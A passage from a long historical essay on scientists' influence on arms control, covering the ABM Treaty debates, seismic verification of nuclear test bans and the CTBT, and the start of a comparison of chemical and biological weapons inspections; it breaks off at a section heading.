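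The Joint Chiefs of Staff and important congressional committees still wanted a system. On 14 September Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make its absence an election issue. Four days later McNamara gave a speech that mostly argued against missile defence but announced a "light" system called Sentinel, directed at China. Primack and von Hippel call it "a Republican-oriented system". McNamara cited the scientists' opposition to a heavy system but left out that all of them except John Foster, then the director of defence research, also opposed the light one.

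The advisers had President Johnson's attention before he decided, and he had no obvious reason to doubt their competence or fairness. He went against their advice because following it had become politically damaging.

### The Senate fight of 1969

Residents objected when the army began acquiring land for Sentinel missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities, and scientists who had since left government joined them. In March 1969 Nixon, by then president, announced a revised version of Sentinel called Safeguard. It used much the same equipment but moved the sites away from the cities, and its main purpose was now to protect the Minuteman missiles, which carried American nuclear warheads.

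In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee had heard no witnesses against the programme. The Foreign Relations Committee therefore set up a subcommittee under Albert Gore, the senator who had proposed a limited test ban in 1958. Its witnesses in March 1969 included Hans Bethe and former presidential science advisers. They argued that even Chinese missiles could easily penetrate the defence and that building it could start a new arms race. Over time the opponents concentrated on the technical argument, apparently hoping to persuade senators who did not share their view of the Soviet Union.

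The administration struggled to find independent scientists on its side. Melvin Laird, the new secretary of defence, was challenged to name some and gave a list of eight. Gore invited four of them. One declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified", and the other three supported deployment without trying to rebut the technical objections. Foster cited an expert panel's report to support Safeguard, but the physicist Sidney Drell, who was on the panel, said that Foster's remarks implied recommendations the panel had not made.

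In August the Senate split 50–50 on the critical vote, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour of Safeguard. Machol (1982), in *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, thinks this was the first time the technical arguments in such a decision had been fully aired in public. However, Doty points out that the two groups of scientists were mostly answering different questions. Supporters argued that Minuteman was becoming vulnerable, while opponents argued that Safeguard could not protect it. Both could be right, and neither side paid much attention to the administration's political claim that Safeguard would be a useful bargaining chip in arms talks.

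### An inquiry into the witnesses

One quarrel from the hearings continued for years. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his work at RAND, supported Safeguard, and George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opposed it. They disagreed about how many of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by up to 500 large Soviet missiles. Rathjens estimated that 25 per cent, or 250 missiles, would survive, and Wohlstetter estimated 5 per cent, or 50.

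Wohlstetter prompted the Operations Research Society of America to investigate the professional conduct of the debate. Operations research is the use of mathematics to analyse how military or industrial systems perform. The society largely sided with Wohlstetter in its report, which filled an entire issue of its journal in September 1971. According to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971), the society called the testimony of Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error". The three replied with a 26-page statement.

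Doty accepted that Rathjens had made some small errors, but he thought the inquiry had missed the main point. The two men's estimates differed because they had assumed different values for the accuracy, number and power of Soviet warheads and the strength of American silos. If they had used the same assumptions, high-school mathematics would have given them the same answer. The figure of 500 attacking missiles also happened to make the best case for Safeguard. If there were far fewer, plenty of Minuteman missiles would survive without Safeguard, and if there were many more, they would overwhelm it. Under the society's own guidelines, analysts were supposed to check how much their results depended on their assumptions, yet the report did not mention this.

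Doty also found that the report applied a double standard. It accepted Wohlstetter's assumption that the Soviet Union could retarget missiles within seconds to replace any that failed, although Wohlstetter did not claim that anyone could do this yet. But it required scientists who doubted another form of attack to show that no reasonable version of it could succeed. Wohlstetter belonged to the society, while none of the six people the report criticised did. Five of the twelve members of the society's council objected to the inquiry. Almost everyone Doty knew who understood the subject in detail judged the report according to their position on Safeguard. Doty's own sympathies were also fairly clear, but his point about the 500 missiles does not depend on them.

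Doty proposed instead that congressional committees hire a small, balanced panel of respected scientists for each two-year Congress. The panel would help choose witnesses, question them at the hearings and write an evaluation of their testimony, and its members would agree to stay out of the public debate on the subject. Senators would then have had advisers who could ask in public why Wohlstetter and Rathjens disagreed. It would have been hard to find prominent scientists who had not taken sides, since by Doty's own account there were none left on ABM by 1969.

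### Physicists and programmers

Almost all the famous witnesses against Safeguard were physicists or other natural scientists, but a missile defence also depends on software. Its computers have to recognise an attack, track thousands of objects and direct the interceptors within minutes, and nobody can test the whole system under real conditions.

*Arguments that Count* (Slayton, 2013) compares how physicists and computing experts assessed missile defence. Physicists had established ways of arguing that it would fail. For example, there is no air above the atmosphere to slow a light decoy, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar has difficulty telling them apart. Physicists who favoured missile defence had to accept this and could only argue about how to get round it.

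Computing experts knew from experience that large programs contain errors. But their field was young, and it had no comparable way to show that a particular unwritten program would fail when needed. Their warnings carried less weight in 1969 but became much more prominent in the 1980s, when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a far more ambitious defence that critics called Star Wars. Cimbala (2014), in *Review Essay (No. 21)*, singles out Slayton's idea of "arbitrary complexity" to explain that software remains so difficult because people and institutions keep changing what a program has to do.

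Differences between the two fields may not be the whole explanation, because physicists also had wartime prestige and a decade of access to the White House, which computing experts lacked. Slayton's account still suggests that technical experts are more likely to be heeded when their field has an agreed way of showing that something will not work. People who test AI models today are probably closer to the programmers of 1969 than to the physicists.

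### What the treaty allowed

The close vote changed the American negotiating position. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted the United States to exploit its lead in electronics and build a better defence than the Soviet Union could. By the autumn of 1969 they doubted that Congress would pay for the 12 planned sites, so they began to support a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to the few sites that Congress would fund. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a low limit because they thought the technology was dangerous.

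In April 1970 the American delegation proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle at once. The Pentagon soon regretted the offer and pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, eventually concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A protocol signed in 1974 reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar further inland could help run a nationwide defence.

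Each side relied on national technical means to check the other, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or hide things from them. This avoided the argument about foreign inspectors that had held up the test ban. It also made definitions important, so the negotiators had to specify how powerful a radar could be and which tests would make an anti-aircraft missile count as an ABM interceptor. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have broken it, but the Pentagon preferred a greater risk of Soviet cheating to giving up its own testing.

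The treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two sides could raise ambiguous activities, exchange information voluntarily, agree on how to dismantle equipment and consider amendments. The Geneva test-ban talks had lacked such a forum for new technical questions. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*, the United States and four former Soviet republics used the commission in 1997 to clarify the line between defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty limited, and defences against shorter-range ones.

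The commission could not force anyone to comply. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inland. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty. Verification caught the violation before the radar was finished, but getting the Soviet Union to tear it down took a change of political leadership in Moscow.

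### Kissinger's private channel

Gerard Smith, a lawyer who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation. It included diplomats, military officers and the physicist Harold Brown, who had attended the White House meeting of January 1967. In early 1971 Kissinger began negotiating separately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Smith learned of their agreement only shortly before it was announced on 20 May. Under the agreement, the two governments would concentrate on an ABM treaty that year and also agree on some limits on offensive weapons. This broke a deadlock, because the Soviet Union had wanted to negotiate only on ABM.

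Smith and other critics blamed the private channel for leaving unclear whether the offensive limits would cover missiles on submarines. Kissinger had apparently left that choice to the Soviet side, and the United States then had to bargain to get those missiles included. A delegation that had spent more than a year on the details would probably have noticed the gap. The gap damaged the separate interim agreement on offensive weapons, which the two countries signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, but had little effect on the treaty itself.

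The best-known ambiguity in the ABM Treaty arose in the ordinary negotiations and concerned future defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* describes an agreed statement that required the parties to discuss limits on such systems in the commission. In the 1980s Reagan's officials argued that the treaty allowed some of these systems to be tested, and Maurer describes the negotiating record as ambiguous. A technically competent delegation had not prevented the ambiguity, perhaps because neither side could say much about weapons that did not exist.

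Kissinger also had reason to be secretive, because the administration was badly divided over ABM and leaks had repeatedly hurt its case in Congress. Keeping the experts out let him move faster, but he made some mistakes that they might have caught.

### Experts or interests

Adler argues that the treaty originated in the ideas of a group of American experts. One could object that both governments had good reasons to sign it regardless of what the experts thought.

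Money was one factor. Johnson sided with McNamara against deployment in 1965, when a $20 billion defence would have competed for funds with the Vietnam War and his social programmes. He could have saved the money by cancelling the system without a treaty, but he feared that conservatives would punish him for acting alone. An agreement with the Soviet Union would have given him political cover.

Adler himself lists several other Soviet motives. Soviet leaders saw that the United States was ahead in technology and was about to put multiple warheads on its missiles. They wanted formal recognition of their rough parity in nuclear forces, better relations with the West and more money for the civilian economy. They might have signed for these reasons without believing that missile defence was destabilising.

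Soviet scientists were hearing the American argument from 1964, and the official position began to change in late 1967, but this timing does not settle whether the argument caused the change. Soviet missile forces were also growing quickly in those years, and specialists date a change in Soviet military doctrine to between 1964 and the end of 1966. Haas's method of comparing a government's views before and after experts become active is not much help when so many things changed at once.

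The result is clearer for the United States. President Johnson received much the same technical advice in 1965 and 1967 but made opposite decisions. Politics better explains the difference, which counts against any simple claim that the experts were in control.

The treaty's tight limits on defensive weapons are harder to explain in terms of interests. Laird and Packard did not think missile defence was dangerous, and they accepted the limits because Congress would not fund more. But Congress was reluctant partly because scientists had spent months explaining why Safeguard would not work. Suburban residents who did not want nuclear missiles nearby also influenced Congress, and it is hard to say how many votes each group changed. The scientists seem to have had more effect as public witnesses in 1969 than as confidential advisers in 1967.

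Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) combines the two kinds of explanation, arguing that a country's domestic structure determines when experts get a hearing and what happens to their advice afterwards. In the centralised Soviet system, scientists had very few ways to reach the leaders, but once the leaders accepted an idea, they could carry it out without much opposition. American scientists had many ways to influence policy, and those who had failed to persuade the president could try the Senate. But their opponents could do the same, so any success could be reversed.

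This account fits the ABM case well, including the recovery from the defeat of 1967. It explains less well why Soviet leaders became receptive when they did, which probably had more to do with the missile build-up and the wish for parity. Most plausibly, the experts supplied the idea of limiting defences and much of the case against Safeguard, while cost, parity and a nearly evenly divided Senate gave politicians reasons to act on them.

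### The American withdrawal

The treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events put its "supreme interests" at risk. Officials at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff insisted on this clause over the objections of colleagues who thought it unnecessary. Many of these officials had always seen the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology improved and Congress was willing to pay for it.

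By the late 1990s their successors thought that time had come. They worried about the small missile arsenals of countries such as North Korea. The physicists' argument that thousands of warheads would overwhelm any defence did not apply to these arsenals. The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002. Construction of a site in Alaska began a few days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Cimbala describes the test results under Bush and his successor as mixed, even in conditions that seemed to favour the defence.

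The withdrawal was also an imperfect test of the scientists' original prediction. Three weeks before it took effect, the United States and Russia signed a treaty to reduce their deployed warheads, contrary to what the theory would suggest. But the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences, though he may have wanted them anyway.

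## Seismologists and the test ban, 1974 to 1996

The treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said in the meantime that they would respect the limit.

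The technical problem was in one way easier than at Geneva, because foreign seismographs could easily detect the large Soviet explosions and seismologists could tell them from earthquakes. The dispute was over their size. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Michael Krepon, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, describes the treaty in those years as "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating".

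Three congressional committees requested a study from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. The office published *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* in 1988. The report's advisory panel included university seismologists, scientists from the weapons laboratories, a former director of the CIA, and Wolfgang Panofsky, who had been in the American delegation of 1959.

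### Why Soviet tests looked too large

To estimate the size of an explosion, a seismologist measures the height of a particular wave on the record and corrects it for distance. This gives the magnitude, *m*. Explosions whose yield *Y* is already known then supply a formula that connects the two:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

With the yield *Y* in kilotons, *a* is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. The 1959 delegations had argued over both constants.

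American seismologists knew the yields of their own country's tests and of some French ones, so their formula mostly described Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten. It absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the first waves to reach a distant station. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. An explosion of the same yield therefore has a larger magnitude there, so *a* is larger.

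Suppose *a* is larger by an amount *d*, and an analyst uses the Nevada formula anyway.

1. The Soviet explosion has a magnitude of *a* + *d* + *b* log *Y*.
2. The analyst looks for the yield *Y′* that would produce this magnitude in Nevada, so *a* + *b* log *Y′* = *a* + *d* + *b* log *Y*.
3. The two *a*s cancel, leaving log *Y′* = log *Y* + *d*/*b*.
4. The analyst's estimate is therefore *Y′* = *Y* × 10^(*d*/*b*).

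The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used a shift of 0.35 in calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted. The US government kept its own constants secret, but 0.75 is a typical published value of *b* for P waves. With these numbers, *d*/*b* is about 0.47 and yields are overestimated by a factor of 2.9, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would be estimated at about 440. In *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) used a *b* of 0.9, which would put the same test at about 370 kilotons.

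| Shift *d* | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test, *b* = 0.75 | Apparent yield, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 380 kilotons | 320 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 440 kilotons | 370 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 510 kilotons | 420 kilotons |

Seismologists could estimate the shift without visiting the Soviet Union. P waves pass through the hot zone under Nevada, but surface waves largely miss it. Among explosions that produced equally strong surface waves, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 higher at the Soviet site. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity in the western United States also pointed to hot rock. Government-supported panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government increased it several times in the decade before 1988.

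Even with the right correction, individual estimates scatter. Officials usually put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons had a 95 per cent chance of lying between 75 and 300. If a country tests exactly at the limit, about half its tests will appear to exceed it. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions after 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons. About the same number of American tests did too when analysts treated them the same way. Sykes and his colleagues put the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 161 kilotons, with an average just under 150. They had chosen the shift of 0.35 to make the P waves agree with the surface waves, not to clear the Soviet Union.

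People who suspected cheating also pointed out that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew noticeably about two years after the signing, as if the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then ignored it. However, a similar pattern had occurred there in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet military may have moved its larger tests there from an Arctic site. Sykes concluded in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that the limit had restrained the development of Soviet warheads.

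Sykes favoured further limits on testing, so a sceptical official might have discounted his numbers. Milo Nordyke was harder to discount because he led the treaty verification programme at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. On 26 February 1987 he told a Senate committee that the laboratory's statistical studies were consistent with Soviet compliance. Twelve days later, the administration reported to Congress that it had found a likely violation. The administration may have relied partly on other intelligence, though a Defense Intelligence Agency panel had concluded that seismic evidence was the most reliable kind.

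### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Instruments inside the Soviet Union would show directly how well its rock carried seismic waves. The American and Soviet governments had argued about such stations since 1958, and a private American group was the first to get permission. On 28 May 1986 Adrian DeWind of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organisation, signed an agreement in Moscow with Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The agreement provided for three American stations near the Semipalatinsk test site. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), present the episode as proof that private organisations can achieve things politicians cannot.

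The NRDC arranged access, and university seismologists took the measurements. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that a team from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) quoted Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist in charge, as saying there were about a dozen instruments. Cochran hoped to show that monitoring stations for a test ban were feasible. In October the NRDC and the Academy agreed to build a computer network linking six stations with laboratories and offices in both countries.

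The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests when the first station went in, so the scientists began by measuring background noise and studying how well high-frequency waves travelled. In September 1987 fourteen Americans and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions to see what the stations could pick up. One recording from the project clearly shows a chemical explosion of only 0.01 kilotons 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

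High frequencies mattered because they made cheating harder. By 1988 seismologists estimated that a large cavity would weaken an explosion's signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies and only 7 to 10 at high ones, far less than the 300 feared in 1959. High frequencies also help reveal a test masked by an earthquake. A Norwegian station once recorded a Soviet explosion of about half a kiloton during the shaking from a large earthquake elsewhere in the Soviet Union. The explosion was invisible on the ordinary record but clear once analysts filtered out the low frequencies.

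Seismologists disagreed about how much the new data would improve monitoring. Doubters pointed out that a few stations near one test site could not show how waves travelled across the rest of a huge country, where a secret test might take place. The chemical explosions were also far too small to settle the argument about 150-kiloton tests directly, because the right correction may differ for very small yields. The administration had maintained since 1983 that distant seismographs were not accurate enough for effective verification.

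The project's political effect was probably greater than its technical one. It showed that the Soviet government would now accept American scientists and instruments near its most secret sites. It is difficult to say how much the seismologists themselves changed, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted a test ban anyway. The case fits Evangelista's account of Soviet politics well, since Velikhov had direct access to Gorbachev and needed to persuade few other people.

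### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted a different technique, called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and shortens its working length. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so technicians can calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens.

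The administration proposed using CORRTEX at every test above 50 kilotons. Its stated uncertainty was a factor of 1.3, much better than the factor of two that officials quoted for seismology. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought this comparison was unfair. Combining several kinds of seismic wave would reduce the uncertainty to about 1.5. If the Soviet Union also let outsiders measure a few explosions independently, seismologists could correct their formula for the site and reach 1.3 as well. CORRTEX required foreign staff and equipment at every test, and it could not detect secret ones.

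In 1987 the American and Soviet governments brought senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. The two sides agreed to try their methods together on real explosions instead of arguing about whose was better. Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* dates the formal agreement to 30 May 1988. Each country would explode one nuclear device at its own test site, and teams from both countries would measure each explosion on site with their own equipment. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

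On the day of the second test, the administration announced that the experiments had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX, "our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). Analysts had had little time to compare the results, which later showed that seismology had also performed well. Sykes and a colleague, Göran Ekström, estimated the Soviet explosion's yield at 115 to 122 kilotons, and Ringdal and Marshall, working independently with seismic data, estimated it at 113 to 117.

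Ringdal and Marshall's estimate depended on a single older explosion. In 1965 Soviet engineers had used a nuclear device to dig a reservoir near the test site. A scaling rule applied to the crater's published radius of 204 metres gave a yield of 111 kilotons, which Ringdal and Marshall used to set the constant in their formula. They warned that if this figure was 10 per cent too low, all their other yields would be too. They also found that P-wave magnitudes differed by about 0.15 between two parts of the test site. Given the slope in their formula, this would make an explosion in one part look nearly 50 per cent larger than an identical one a few kilometres away. The agreement with the 1988 result was encouraging, but one explosion could not validate the method for the whole site.

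The participants valued the personal contact more than the measurements. In Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, calls the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the main result. The weapon scientists had a credibility with their own governments that the NRDC's seismologists lacked, because nobody could suspect weapon scientists of wanting to abolish their own work. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator from 1988, was a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

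The two countries then negotiated a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests, and both ratified the treaty in 1990. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test before the treaty came into force that December, so American technicians never used CORRTEX at a Soviet test under the treaty.

### Twenty years of preparation for a complete ban

A complete ban is harder to monitor than a limit of 150 kilotons, because monitors have to find the smallest explosions a state might want to hide. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that stations outside the Soviet Union and other national technical means could monitor explosions above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Monitoring smaller ones would require stations inside the country and rules on large chemical explosions. Most experts thought a good network with those rules could monitor explosions down to about 5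 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, there was no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably identify a muffled explosion.

Another group of scientists had been working on this problem since 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments appointed its members, most of them seismologists. Frode Ringdal, who later estimated the yield of the joint Soviet test, served as its scientific secretary. The group's job was to work out how countries could exchange seismic data and analyse it together. It had no mandate to judge whether the resulting system would be good enough to verify a test ban.

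This restriction kept the group away from the question of how large a hidden explosion was tolerable, which had caused so much trouble in 1958. It also allowed countries that disagreed about a test ban to take part, because a delegate could help design a data format without conceding anything about whether his government should stop testing.

The group tested its ideas in three international trials. In the first, in 1984, the participating countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times and heights of waves, over the telecommunications network of the world's weather services. In 1991 they exchanged complete digital recordings, which several experimental centres analysed. The third trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. Its main stations sent data continuously to a single centre near Washington, which could request recordings from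 a second set of stations as needed.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of this design. Its International Monitoring System has 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that supply it on request. The total is close to the number of land posts the Geneva experts recommended in 1958. The negotiators added stations that detect explosions in the oceans and the atmosphere, and others that sample the air for radioactive material, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. A data centre in Vienna processes the results and shares them with every member state, but each government decides for itself whether a country has broken the treaty.

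The group probably saved the negotiators years of argument over equipment and procedures. But it had little control over when negotiations began, and its members worked for nearly two decades before the end of the Cold War made a complete ban politically possible. Its mandate also did not cover some of the most difficult questions, such as what would justify an on-site inspection and how many countries had to ratify the treaty.

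Those political questions caused most of the later trouble. The conference required consensus, and India objected to the text. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996, after which supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. The negotiators had also decided that the treaty would come into force only after 44 named countries had ratified it. Nine of them still have not, including the United States, Russia and China, so the treaty is not legally in force, although it has a world-class detection network.

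The network still operates. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) reports that the network, which the CTBTO runs, can detect nuclear explosions of about 0.5 kilotons or more and detected all six tests North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. The first was probably smaller than 1 kiloton, and the network was far from complete at the time. However, North Korea made no serious attempt to hide its tests, so detecting them is little evidence of how well the network would detect explosions that a state had muffled.

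In October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Tonga had ratified it that year, but some nuclear powers still had not. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring work. Until the treaty comes into force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection under it.

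### Whether better measurements settle disputes

In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher doubts that technical experts can take the politics out of arms control. How much verification a government demands depends on its beliefs about its rivals, the usefulness of nuclear weapons and international politics, which scientific evidence cannot settle. She argues that supporters who present a treaty as purely technical often help their opponents, who can raise technical objections that nobody can disprove even when they oppose the treaty for other reasons.

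The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit largely supports her view. The administration insisted on the more intrusive of two methods that could have been equally accurate. Greater accuracy would also have made less difference to a state considering cheating than the debate implied. If seismologists remove the geological error and are left with a random uncertainty of a factor of two, a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of being measured below 150. The state cannot know in advance whether the error will make its test look smaller or larger, and every further test increases the risk of exposure.

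The same thing happened with the complete test ban after 1996. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and opponents argued that it could not be verified. The monitoring network has improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not voted again.

Gallagher's argument is weaker on the geological correction. The US government raised its correction several times because the evidence had changed, even under an administration that distrusted the Soviet Union and disliked test bans. Without that evidence, American officials would have kept mistaking legal tests for violations two or three times over the limit. Some technical objections were also sincere and correct, including the doubts about muffled explosions below 1 or 2 kilotons. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a critic is worried about detection or using it as an excuse, so her claim about hidden motives is hard to test.

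A dispute that began in February 2026 shows how measurement can narrow a disagreement without ending it. The United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a station in Kazakhstan that had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* adds that he accused China of muffling the explosion in a cavity.

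Floyd at first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. China's ambassador used this statement to reject the accusation (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). On 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that the stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the size at which the network could identify a nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association considers the available data inconclusive. If the disputed event was nuclear, it may have been hundreds of times smaller than the 150-kiloton tests the two sides argued about in the 1980s.

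More sensitive instruments might help with the next such event. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). In the meantime, the Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites, which would require the kind of access American and Soviet scientists had in 1986 and 1988. Relations between American and Chinese specialists are far from allowing such access. Valerio and McCarthy reported in July, in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (2026), that Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who had studied underground nuclear tests, had been detained in China since November 2024 on spying charges.

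## Why chemical weapons got inspectors and biological weapons did not

A seismologist can record a nuclear explosion from another continent. A factory that makes nerve agent gives off no such signal and may look much like one that makes pesticide. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon may look like one that grows it for a vaccine. To check a ban on chemical or biological weapons, inspectors usually have to enter civilian buildings whose owners have trade secrets to protect.

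The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical ones. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has several hundred staff in The Hague, while the biological treaty has a support office of four people in Geneva. Most countries belong to both treaties, so the main question is why they accepted inspectors for one and not the other.

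### Why the biological ban came first

In 1925 governments agreed not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but they could still make and store both. In 1972 they agreed on a short treaty that banned biological weapons altogether but provided for no inspections. The United States and Britain would not accept such a simple treaty for chemical weapons. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that one of their reasons was the greater military value of chemical weapons. Armies had used them repeatedly, whereas biological weapons seemed too unpredictable for the battlefield.

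Inspections hardly seemed worth the trouble if a rival would gain little by cheating. But the Soviet Union valued biological weapons more than that reasoning assumed, and it secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The chemical talks went on for two more decades. According to Bernauer, governments did not pursue them systematically until 1980. In 1984 they agreed on the structure of a joint draft, which they called the "rolling text" and revised every year.

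### How chemical inspections work

The treaty treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose for it, such as making medicine, and holds an amount that fits that purpose. No inspectorate could check every chemical on that basis, so the treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A fourth category covers factories that make unlisted chemicals.

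| Group | Example | Plants declared above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and close precursors with few civilian uses | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams a year in most cases | All declared plants |
| Schedule 2: dangerous chemicals with modest commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in some inks | 1 tonne a year for most | 10 tonnes a year for most |
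| Schedule 3: dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other plants making organic chemicals | Many ordinary chemical works | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes a year |

Suppose a company uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. A chemist could also turn thiodiglycol into mustard gas.

1. The company reports the amount to its government.
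2. The government includes the plant in its annual declaration to the OPCW.
3. The amount is above 10 tonnes, so the OPCW can send inspectors, with at least 48 hours' notice.
4. The inspectors compare the thiodiglycol the company bought with the ink it sold, look at the equipment, and may take samples to check for Schedule 1 chemicals.

A government that wanted to make mustard gas would probably not do it in a plant it had declared, so the treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

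#### Managed access

A site that has nothing to do with chemical weapons may still contain military or commercial secrets. Under managed access, the inspected state can hide these from inspectors while showing that it complies with the treaty. It may cover equipment, turn off computers and remove sensitive papers. It may insist that a chemical analysis report only whether a listed chemical is present, so that the result doesn't reveal a secret formula. If there are too many rooms to inspect, the inspectors can choose some at random. If the state keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show them in another way that it is complying.

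Earlier treaties had used parts of this idea. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes the inspection rules in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Escorts could keep inspectors away from covered objects and small containers, but had to declare whether these held any of the weapons the treaty limited. Inspectors could look into a hardened aircraft shelter from outside, but needed permission to enter. Tanks and aircraft are large enough for this to work fairly well. A few litres of nerve agent are much easier to hide, so the chemical negotiators had to think harder about what an inspector would learn from a partial view.

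### What the chemical industry contributed

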